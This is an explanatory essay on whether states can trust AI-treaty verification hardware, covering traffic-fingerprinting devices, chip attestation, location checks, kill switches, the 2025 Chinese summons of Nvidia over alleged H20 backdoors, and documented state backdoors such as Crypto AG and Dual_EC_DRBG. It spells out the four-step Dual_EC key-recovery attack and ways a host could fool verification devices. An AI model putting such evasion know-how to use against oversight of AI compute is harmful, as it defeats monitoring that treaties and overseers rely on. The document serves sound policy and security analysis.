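# Trusting verification hardware between states that distrust its manufacturers

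## What must be trusted when a machine checks a treaty?

Verification hardware is equipment that helps one state judge whether another is keeping an agreement. States have long used it in arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States relied on purpose-built equipment to check that the missiles leaving one Soviet plant were of a permitted kind. Researchers now propose comparable equipment for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train the most capable AI systems in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips. Because chips are physical objects, they are easier to control than the data and algorithms that also go into an AI system, so a state that wants to limit AI can ask for limits on what the chips do.

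Human inspectors could not enforce such limits by themselves. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey of how states could check AI agreements, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that the world already has millions of AI chips, too many to examine physically at short intervals. Devices would have to do most of the monitoring. But several of the mechanisms that treaties would need most, including meters built into chips, are still in research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

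Whoever builds the verification devices gains a new kind of influence over the treaty. Only a handful of countries have firms that can make advanced chips, and some of those countries are parties to the rivalry that makes verification necessary. A state that doubts its rival's claims about AI training gains little from a verification chip if it has to trust that rival to have made the chip honestly.

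### Two states and one device

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. One has a large data centre, and the other wants evidence that no forbidden training happens there. The state or company that runs the facility is the host, and the state or body that checks it is the inspector (AI papers usually call them the prover and the verifier). Under a mutual agreement, each state is a host at home and an inspector abroad, so it has the concerns of both.

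*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that could sit on the wires connecting the data centre to the outside world, where all traffic in and out would pass through it. The device computes a short fingerprint of each piece of traffic and sends the inspector only the fingerprints, while the host stores the traffic itself. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random and demands the matching data. The host delivers the data to a separate, guarded computing facility, which checks that the data match the fingerprints and reruns the computations to see whether the host described them truthfully. The inspector learns the outcome without reading the data. The device cannot directly stop a secret training run, but it makes the results hard to get out of the building.

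The inspector needs to test only a small sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector tests *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 tests give a 96 percent chance, however much traffic the data centre carries. But the formula assumes that all the traffic left a true fingerprint. A device that skips certain packets, or substitutes the fingerprint of something harmless, defeats the sampling because every record the inspector asks for will pass.

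The inspector fears that the device will give a false report. The host might tamper with it after delivery, or the host's own industry might have built a blind spot into it.

The host fears that the device could leak data. In the placement that Cankaya and colleagues describe, traffic reaches the device after the data centre has decrypted it, so customers' requests and the models' answers pass through in readable form. If the device secretly served the inspector, it could leak some of this data, perhaps by encoding it in the exact timing of the fingerprints it sends. It could also reveal where valuable chips are. And because all traffic has to pass through it, it could cut the data centre off on a signal from abroad.

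Hosts have acted on such fears before. Harack and colleagues recount that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime.

Cankaya and colleagues list both fears among their design requirements and try to address them with a layout that never requires both sides to trust the same processor. Using a single box from one maker resolves neither fear, and which fear is worse depends on whose industry built the box.

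### Hashes, signatures, keys and firmware

The fingerprint in the example is a hash commitment. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. The same data always produce the same string, a tiny change in the data produces a very different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data that produce the same string. When the host lets the inspector have the string, it commits itself to the data without showing them. Anyone who sees the data later can recompute the string and check that it matches.

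A digital signature shows where a message came from. The device uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a signature for each message. The inspector uses the matching public key to confirm that only a holder of the private key could have made that signature, and that nobody has changed the message since.

The root of trust is the small part of a computer, including a built-in key, that all the computer's other security claims depend on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has such a key in its hardware. A chip can use this key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it runs, which an inspector can check remotely. Harack and colleagues write that the result is reliable only if nobody has compromised the root of trust.

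Firmware is the basic software that a maker stores in a device. It starts before the other software and runs beneath it. Makers replace firmware after sale to repair faults, and a well-designed chip accepts a new version only if it carries the maker's signature. This keeps outsiders from installing their own, but whoever holds the signing key can change what a device does long after both sides have approved it.

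The cryptography is the dependable part of the arrangement. The same methods protect most internet traffic. Harack and colleagues judge that cryptographic claims can be at least as reliable in practice as physical ones. But a signature proves only which key signed a message. A chip with a hidden second mode can put a genuine signature on a false fingerprint, and the inspector's check will still succeed.

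### Where someone could alter a chip

On August 25, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps the American military judge whether its chips are safe from sabotage, published a catalogue of threats to custom chips. It has 18 categories, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The guidance covers the process from the first design requirements through manufacture and packaging to delivery, including the user documentation, according to a summary by Rambus, a company that sells chip technology. Six stages matter most for the device in the data centre and the AI chips around it.

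**Purchased design blocks.** Engineers usually design a large chip by buying finished blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller, and connecting them. A seller may deliver a block only as a list of circuit elements and connections, which gives the buyer little to review. The big sellers are Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, and the American firms Synopsys and Cadence.

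**Design software.** Programs turn the engineers' description of a chip into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys and Cadence lead here too, along with the US-based software arm of Germany's Siemens. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) demonstrates on open-source design tools that an attacker who compromises the tools, or the software they depend on, can affect both the design and later stages without involving the chip's own engineers.

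The **foundry**, the factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, could depart from the design it receives. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

**Packaging.** An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package, with stacks of fast memory beside the processor. TSMC dominates advanced packaging as well. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. At this stage an attacker could swap in a different piece of silicon without changing the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Cankaya and colleagues), citing the survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), lists such a swap among the attacks that no later update can repair.

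A chip's **firmware and signing keys** normally belong to the company that designed it. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, with Nvidia far in the lead, while the Chinese company Huawei designs its own. An attacker who has the signing key doesn't need access to any factory.

**Shipping.** Taiwanese manufacturers assemble most AI servers, often in plants outside Taiwan, and the finished machines then cross several borders. Anyone left alone with a crate for a few hours could add or swap a part. No country dominates this stage, and every country on the route has an opportunity to tamper with the machines.

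According to Rambus, the NSA guidance deals mainly with packages that contain a single piece of silicon, and it excludes firmware. A leading AI chip has several pieces of silicon in its package and runs firmware, so it falls outside the guidance on both counts.

Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in the industry's concentration, since a few factories are easier to monitor than many. But the concentration also makes the product harder to trust. American firms, or firms in countries allied or friendly to the United States, control nearly every stage of production for the leading chips. If the host is China, it would receive a device from an industry that its rival's government can pressure, and it has no equally advanced supplier of its own. If China supplied the device instead, an American inspector would have the same concern about pressure from the Chinese government.

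### Flaw, backdoor and declared control

An accidental flaw, a backdoor or a declared control function can each give an outsider power over a chip. Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can exploit it, including the maker's enemies. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone added deliberately to gain access or control the user has not agreed to. The specification describes a declared control function, and the user accepts it along with the chip.

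An accidental flaw and a backdoor may look the same under the microscope, because a careful saboteur will choose an alteration that could pass for a mistake. The difference matters little to a military buyer, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines hardware assurance to cover unwanted behaviour whether it comes from an adversary's influence or from known vulnerabilities. It matters to treaty partners because a flaw calls for a repair, while a backdoor is an act of bad faith that could end the agreement. The evidence may never settle which of them the engineers have found.

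Declared controls raise a different problem, because they can openly disable a host's chips, which the host fears a backdoor would do in secret. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits throughout an AI chip that let it work only with a valid signed licence. The chip generates a new random number for each licence so that nobody can reuse an old one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip to check or enforce rules, which a group of states could set together. That processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

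Trust in a licensing system depends on who holds its keys. Harack and colleagues point out that the host could run the system itself, in full view of the inspector. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advise caution when a verification tool can also be used to punish, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Petrie and colleagues' enclosure erases the chip's secrets when somebody tries to break in, and can be set to destroy the chip as well. They keep this mechanism separate from the rule-enforcing processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

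Checking a chip's location can be both a safeguard and a threat. The inspector's computer sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the computer times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance is at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This gives the inspector good evidence that chips have stayed in their declared data centre. But if the host's armed forces depend on such chips, an enemy could use the same data to choose targets, and Harack and colleagues expect militaries to refuse location checks for that reason. Coarser measurements would reduce this risk, but they would also give the inspector less information.

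Whether a chip function is a backdoor depends on whether the host agreed to it and within what limits, not on the circuit itself. A check that can locate a chip to within 300 kilometres becomes a backdoor if somebody secretly adds the means to locate it to within one. The function can also be added after purchase. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that firmware updates could add location tracking to modern AI chips that already have the necessary security features. Suspicions of such backdoors led China's internet regulator to summon Nvidia in 2025.

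### How much proof is enough?

An ordinary buyer wants a chip that is safe enough for the price. Tests on a sample will find most manufacturing defects, because defects occur regardless of which chips are tested. A party to a treaty needs grounds for believing that a hostile intelligence service has not tampered with the device. Such a service can alter only the unit going to the data centre that matters, so that tests on a sample find nothing.

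The claim that a device has no hidden function is also a negative one, and Harack and colleagues explain why negative claims are hard to establish. A state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but to show that something is absent, it may have to rule out every way the thing could be present. They know of no way to examine a finished advanced chip completely without destroying it.

NSA's three levels of assurance guard against increasingly capable attackers. The lowest covers attacks that would take about six person-years of expert work or less and need only one easy point of access. The middle level covers teams that spend up to 50 person-years. The highest is for systems whose failure could threaten the existence of the US government, and it assumes the attacker is a state that has made the operation a national priority and can get into several well-protected places. A device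 used to check compliance with a limit on a decisive technology would plausibly belong at the highest level. Yet the August 2026 report on custom chips covers only the lowest, and NSA's list of its publications, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, shows no equivalent report for the other two.

A treaty party would also lack the accredited suppliers and security-cleared staff that American programmes can use to meet the Pentagon's standard. Under the NSA's scheme, a foreign-owned company that services part of the supply chain counts as an easy point of access, which even the lowest level must guard against. Between rival states, any company will be foreign to at least one side. Ilhan and colleagues found no single countermeasure that gives enough protection between design and manufacture. They recommend layering several, reserving the strictest for the most critical chips, and having neutral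 bodies do the verification.

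## What happened when China questioned Nvidia about backdoors?

Nvidia's dispute with the Chinese government began with the smuggling of AI chips into China. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but traders have been getting them there through third countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the restrictions, has too few resources to track shipments through so many companies and countries. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed that the chips themselves help show their location.

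### The proposals in Congress

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned for regulators to write rules for tracking chips after export and for stopping chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. Foster and independent experts said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

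The bill that followed, the Chip Security Act, included only the tracking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate, and eight House members from both parties, including Foster, introduced a companion bill on May 15. Before exporting a chip, chipmakers would have to add a way to verify its location (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Washington think tank CSIS found no language in the draft suggesting a compulsory kill switch, a function for disabling a chip remotely. The draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

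By mid-May, the American debate included a widely supported location check and a start-up lock that the bill's sponsors had left out. China's regulator would soon link the two.

### The summons of July 31, 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market and limited its performance to satisfy earlier American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia.

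The regulator wrote in its notice that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It gave as grounds that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking, location and remote shutdown were already "mature", in TRT World's translation. Citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, it required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials. Chinese law does not normally treat such a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, a commentary with a translation of the notice.

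The first ground was accurate, but it concerned functions that lawmakers wanted future chips to have. The regulator did not name the experts behind the second. The closest public match is the Reuters report on Foster's plan, in which experts agreed that much of the tracking technology was already in the chips. That claim is weaker than the regulator's, because a tracking service also needs software and a network of computers to time the chip's replies. As for remote shutdown, Foster was asking for rules to create a start-up lock, which is little evidence that the H20 already had one.

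The regulator released no test results, firmware code or circuit images with its notice, and nobody is known to have published technical evidence of an H20 backdoor since. The next day, Chinese experts who supported the summons still spoke of risks "if validated", as CTILS's *Experts* (2025) records. The lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the chip has no backdoor, because an intelligence service that found one might keep it secret. But an outsider has no more reason to suspect the H20 than any other advanced chip whose maker controls the design and the firmware.

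### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control (AP report in CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

The following week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave a fuller answer in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He pointed out that the company's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres. He argued that a control built permanently into the hardware would be a single point of failure for all of them, because anyone who discovered how to operate it could use it and the owner could not remove it with a software update. Reber also rejected a comparison with phone features for finding or erasing a lost device, because those are optional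 software that the user controls.

Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese. Besides reassuring Chinese customers, the company urged American policymakers to drop the idea of tracking or disabling functions in hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch, because thieves and foreign agencies would have good reason to steal a single secret that can disable chips around the world. It is weaker against a location check, because someone who subverts the check can learn or fake a chip's location but can't turn the chip off. The denial also came from the company under suspicion. Nvidia can examine its own designs and firmware, but its customers mostly have to trust what it says.

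### Trackers in the crates

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China illegally. People in the supply chain told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, which contained Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one case from 2024, a source described small devices inside the servers.

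Investigators have long used such trackers to follow smuggled goods and don't need the chipmaker's help to install them, so the trackers are not evidence about the H20's circuits. But the report showed that American agencies were willing to hide equipment in AI hardware on its way to a customer. For a host that has to admit a foreign verification device, this is more troubling than the regulator's claim about the H20, because equipment could be hidden in almost any delivery. A host could reasonably insist on opening and examining every machine before installing it.

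### China's restrictions on buying

Chinese authorities then discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips.

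In January 2026 China loosened its policy and allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites. The Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by December 2026 Nvidia was no longer selling licensed H200 chips there and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced products had brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

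The regulator said it acted to protect Chinese users' data. According to CTILS, Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice and said that a real backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business. The worry about backdoors had a basis in public fact, since prominent members of both American parties wanted the chips tracked, one congressman wanted to be able to stop them from starting, and Nvidia has to obey American law.

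Some market analysts saw the summons as a move in the trade talks between the two governments. It came soon after Washington reopened sales, which fits that view. But the timing would also fit a sincere security review, because Chinese companies were about to place large orders.

The purchase restrictions fit best with a wish to support Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Reuters interpreted the January approvals this way, describing Beijing as weighing its need for AI chips against the development of its own industry. The approvals are also hard to reconcile with the simplest security explanation, because the H200 comes from the same company and the same generation of designs as the H20, so a remote shutdown function in one would probably be in the other. A government might still accept that risk in a shopping company's data centre but not in a ministry, which is roughly the distinction Bloomberg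 described in August 2025.

China could have had all these motives at once, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most. The difference matters to anyone designing a verification device, because better technical evidence could ease a fear of backdoors but wouldn't change a policy of buying Chinese products.

### Nvidia builds a location service

Nvidia was developing software to track chips while it argued against tracking in hardware. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

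In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress that it opposed the Chip Security Act and called the bill's compulsory tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account in November. He recalled that when he discussed tracking with Nvidia representatives in technical meetings, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm the story. Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in telling this story, but Nvidia's next step made it more believable.

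On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. It did not say when the requirement would begin.

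Fleet Intelligence combines server data with measurements of communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). As in the timed challenge described earlier, the delay gives only a maximum distance to the chip, and an extra 0.2 milliseconds anywhere on the route increases that maximum by about 30 kilometres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

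A radius of 20 miles is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, which is mostly what an export inspector needs. It is too coarse for a treaty inspector, who may need to know whether a chip is in the declared data centre or in an undeclared one across town. The imprecision is also some comfort to a host that worries about targeting.

The tool also depends on the customer's cooperation, because a smuggler can leave a chip disconnected or decline to install the software. An auditor can notice that a chip on the sales record has stopped reporting, but somebody then has to visit the site and look for it.

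The new requirement makes Reber's distinction between user-controlled software and a hardware backdoor harder to maintain. Fleet Intelligence is software, customers know about it, and Nvidia's announcement describes no power to turn chips off. By those standards it is a declared function and not a backdoor. But a cloud company that must accept the tool to do business with Nvidia has less choice than a phone owner, and the audits serve the American government.

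### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill has changed since 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. Rehman, who has no legal training, shows from the bill's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the options include regular on-site audits. Rehman rightly objects that regular audits would give a dishonest company time to move its chips in or out, and asks for random or short-notice inspections like those for nuclear sites. Rehman does not discuss one advantage of audits for trust, which is that inspectors can count chips without adding any function to them.

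In July 2026, news broke that Senate leaders planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with one restricting chip sales to China and another restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. In the quoted remarks, Liu warned of damage to global supply chains but did not object to tracking on security grounds.

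Smuggling was still the main American concern when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Some buyers in China evidently want these chips enough to pay smugglers for them, despite their government's allegations about backdoors in the 2025 dispute.

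The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, announced his support for the chip bills the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of December 4, the act was being added to the defence bill but was not yet law.

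### Does export tracking spoil the ground for a treaty?

A treaty would need Chinese officials to accept chips or devices that report on Chinese data centres. American export controls may have made that harder. Reber warned in 2025 that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. The regulator's notice is direct evidence for this, because it cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking as a reason for suspicion, even though Congress had not passed a tracking law at that point.

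Export tracking and treaty verification would use many of the same parts. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location checks can use security features already present in advanced AI chips. A treaty inspector would want to use those same features for attestation. If China first encounters them as a way to enforce American export law, its officials will have reason to distrust them in any later role.

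Supporters of tracking can reply that somebody has to make the technology work before a treaty can use it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. It complains that trade associations want proof at global scale before any requirement takes effect, although nobody can get such proof without deploying the technology. Fleet Intelligence has begun to supply some of that proof. With more than 100,000 chips reporting, Nvidia can learn how often an ordinary network fault makes a chip seem to have moved. An inspector would need to know that rate before accusing a state of cheating.

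However, this experience is limited, because a service can run smoothly for years among willing customers without facing a determined opponent. Most of Nvidia's customers have good reason to cooperate because they want to keep buying chips. A state that wanted to hide a training run could deliberately delay network traffic, take chips apart to extract their keys, or assign its best engineers to forge replies.

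The arrangements around the tool would also have to change, because Nvidia writes the software and an American agency audits the results. A rival state would want to read the software, run some of the timing computers itself and agree in advance how precisely anyone may locate its chips. The safeguards CSIS found in the early draft of the Chip Security Act wouldn't reassure it much, because a promise of due process under American law offers little protection to a Chinese ministry in a conflict with the United States.

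The technical gains look real but partial, and the political harm depends heavily on which functions Congress demands. On-site audits add nothing to the chip. A coarse location check adds a function that a host country could come to accept, particularly if that country helped to run the system. A start-up lock under one government's control is much worse, because it would give that government the power over its rival's computing that China accused Nvidia of already having. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If Congress passed it, Chinese officials could object to American chips without having to prove that they contained a hidden shutdown function.

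Only one episode so far suggests that tracking proposals cause distrust, and China had been trying to replace American chips for years before it. The other bills now before Congress could matter more. Faisal reports that one would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. With fewer American chips arriving legally and state-funded data centres buying Chinese ones, an inspector in China would increasingly deal with Huawei hardware, and would have to ask Huawei much the same questions the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia.

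## Which state backdoors are documented, and which are only alleged?

China's regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But by then American agencies had spent decades hiding weaknesses in other products. Leaked documents and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry describe several of these operations in detail. American officials have often accused Chinese manufacturers of hiding similar weaknesses, but with much less public evidence.

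### Crypto AG

From the 1950s to the 2000s, dozens of governments encrypted their messages on machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had an unwritten understanding with American codebreakers about which countries would get the secure models. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs and took half each, as Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* recounts. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

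The weakness was in the mathematics, so a suspicious customer would have found no extra parts. An electronic cipher machine mixes each message with a long stream of ones and zeros that should look random to anyone without the key. The NSA's Peter Jenks worked out how to generate a stream that looked random but that the agency could break. A CIA cover company passed NSA designs to Motorola, which built them into new machines for Crypto AG. The American agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different guidance on using a machine securely. UC San Diego lecture slides quote a *Washington Post* report that the owners required a rigged algorithm's weakness to escape the usual statistical tests and to be easy to pass off as a mistake if found.

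The *Post* and two broadcasters, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF, exposed the operation in February 2020 using internal CIA and BND documents. *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Délégation des Commissions de gestion), confirmed that foreign intelligence services had owned the company and that it had exported weak machines. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 and later exploited the weaknesses itself, with American consent. The committee also obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation and authenticated it, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

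Buying from a neutral country did not protect Crypto AG's customers. Even the Swiss federal police, who investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, failed to establish who owned it. The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, and stresses that Swiss authorities could inspect what they bought and influence its design. But SRF revealed that another Swiss firm, Omnisec, had sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services.

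### Interception in transit

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked many of the agency's documents in 2013. One of them, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), is an article from an internal newsletter. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets and took them to a secret location. Staff there opened the packages, installed implants that would later contact the NSA, repacked the equipment and sent it on.

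One of these devices was going to Syria's state telecommunications company. Its implant contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency discovered that the country's mobile network used the same equipment. The NSA could then collect records of who was speaking to whom and where they were.

A page from an NSA catalogue describes a firmware implant that the agency could install on certain Dell servers, either over a network or after intercepting a machine. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove the implant.

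NSA staff wrote the newsletter for their colleagues, which makes it strong evidence. It mentions help from other intelligence agencies but none from manufacturers, so buying from an honest manufacturer would not have protected the targets.

### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. A pseudorandom number generator computes a long series of numbers from a small secret called its state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the numbers that follow.

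In June 2006 NIST, the American standards agency, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to work back from the result to the number. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the internal state is *s*, the generator calculates *sQ*, drops the first 16 bits of its horizontal coordinate and outputs the rest. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* becomes the next state.

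Whoever chooses the points can arrange that *P* = *dQ* for a number *d* that they keep secret. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker obtains one output, for example a random number that a server sends openly at the start of an encrypted connection.
2. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and one of these is *sQ*.
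3. The attacker multiplies each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next state.
4. The attacker runs the generator forward from each possible state and keeps the one whose numbers match the next output.

After that the attacker can calculate every later number, including those that become secret keys. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe a test in which they and other researchers replaced the points in real security software with points whose *d* they knew. A small computing cluster broke a connection made with one version of the software in less than three seconds, and a connection made with another in about an hour.

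The NSA chose the points in the standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in effect the public key for some random private key. An attacker needs that private key. Johnson added that generating *Q* by a standard public procedure would have made *d* much harder to know, and that the NSA had rejected the idea and barred him from discussing it publicly. NIST later let users generate their own points but advised against it, and products with different points could not get the certificate that federal buyers look for.

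Before a revision in March 2007, products that mixed fresh data into the state at each request often defeated the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this without helping an attacker.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. Richard George, a former NSA official, has said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points, but the certification rule makes this innocent explanation hard to accept.

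Still, nobody has published *d*, and the researchers' website Project Bullrun leaves open whether the designers intended a backdoor. The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept a key, and NIST's correspondence shows that the NSA chose them. The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the NSA kept the key. NIST dropped the algorithm in 2014, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

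### How an intruder took over Juniper's generator

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC in 2008 to its NetScreen devices, which organisations use to encrypt traffic between their offices. Juniper used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, and said that a second generator processed the output, which would have hidden the raw numbers from an attacker.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran. The two routines shared a counter, and Dual_EC left it at a value that made the second routine exit immediately. The same release lengthened a random number that the devices send openly from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes an attacker needs.

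In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code, replaced *Q*, and changed the expected answer in a self-test. Apparently no other change was necessary. Juniper distributed the intruder's *Q* in its official software until December 2015. Anyone who knew the new *d* could decrypt traffic just by listening to it. Testing the output could not have revealed the change, because numbers made with one *Q* look as random as those made with another. Checkoway and colleagues installed their own *Q* on a real device and decrypted its connections.

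Replacing *Q* created a new key and shut out anyone who held the old one, so the intruder didn't need to steal a key from the NSA or Juniper.

Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a foreign government, which it did not name, had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA, according to Claims Journal's *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020). Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Former employees also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had made Dual_EC a condition of some contracts. The change is therefore well documented, but outsiders can't inspect the evidence that China was responsible.

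The NSA uses the term NOBUS for access that "nobody but us" can use. The Juniper case is a warning to any state that might want such access to a verification device. Two widely used signature schemes, DSA and ECDSA, need a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who can predict that number can calculate the device's private key from a single signature. If the inspector's country secretly built in a random number generator it could predict, in order to read the host's data, the host could take over that backdoor and forge the device's reports.

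### When unexplained choices turned out to be sound

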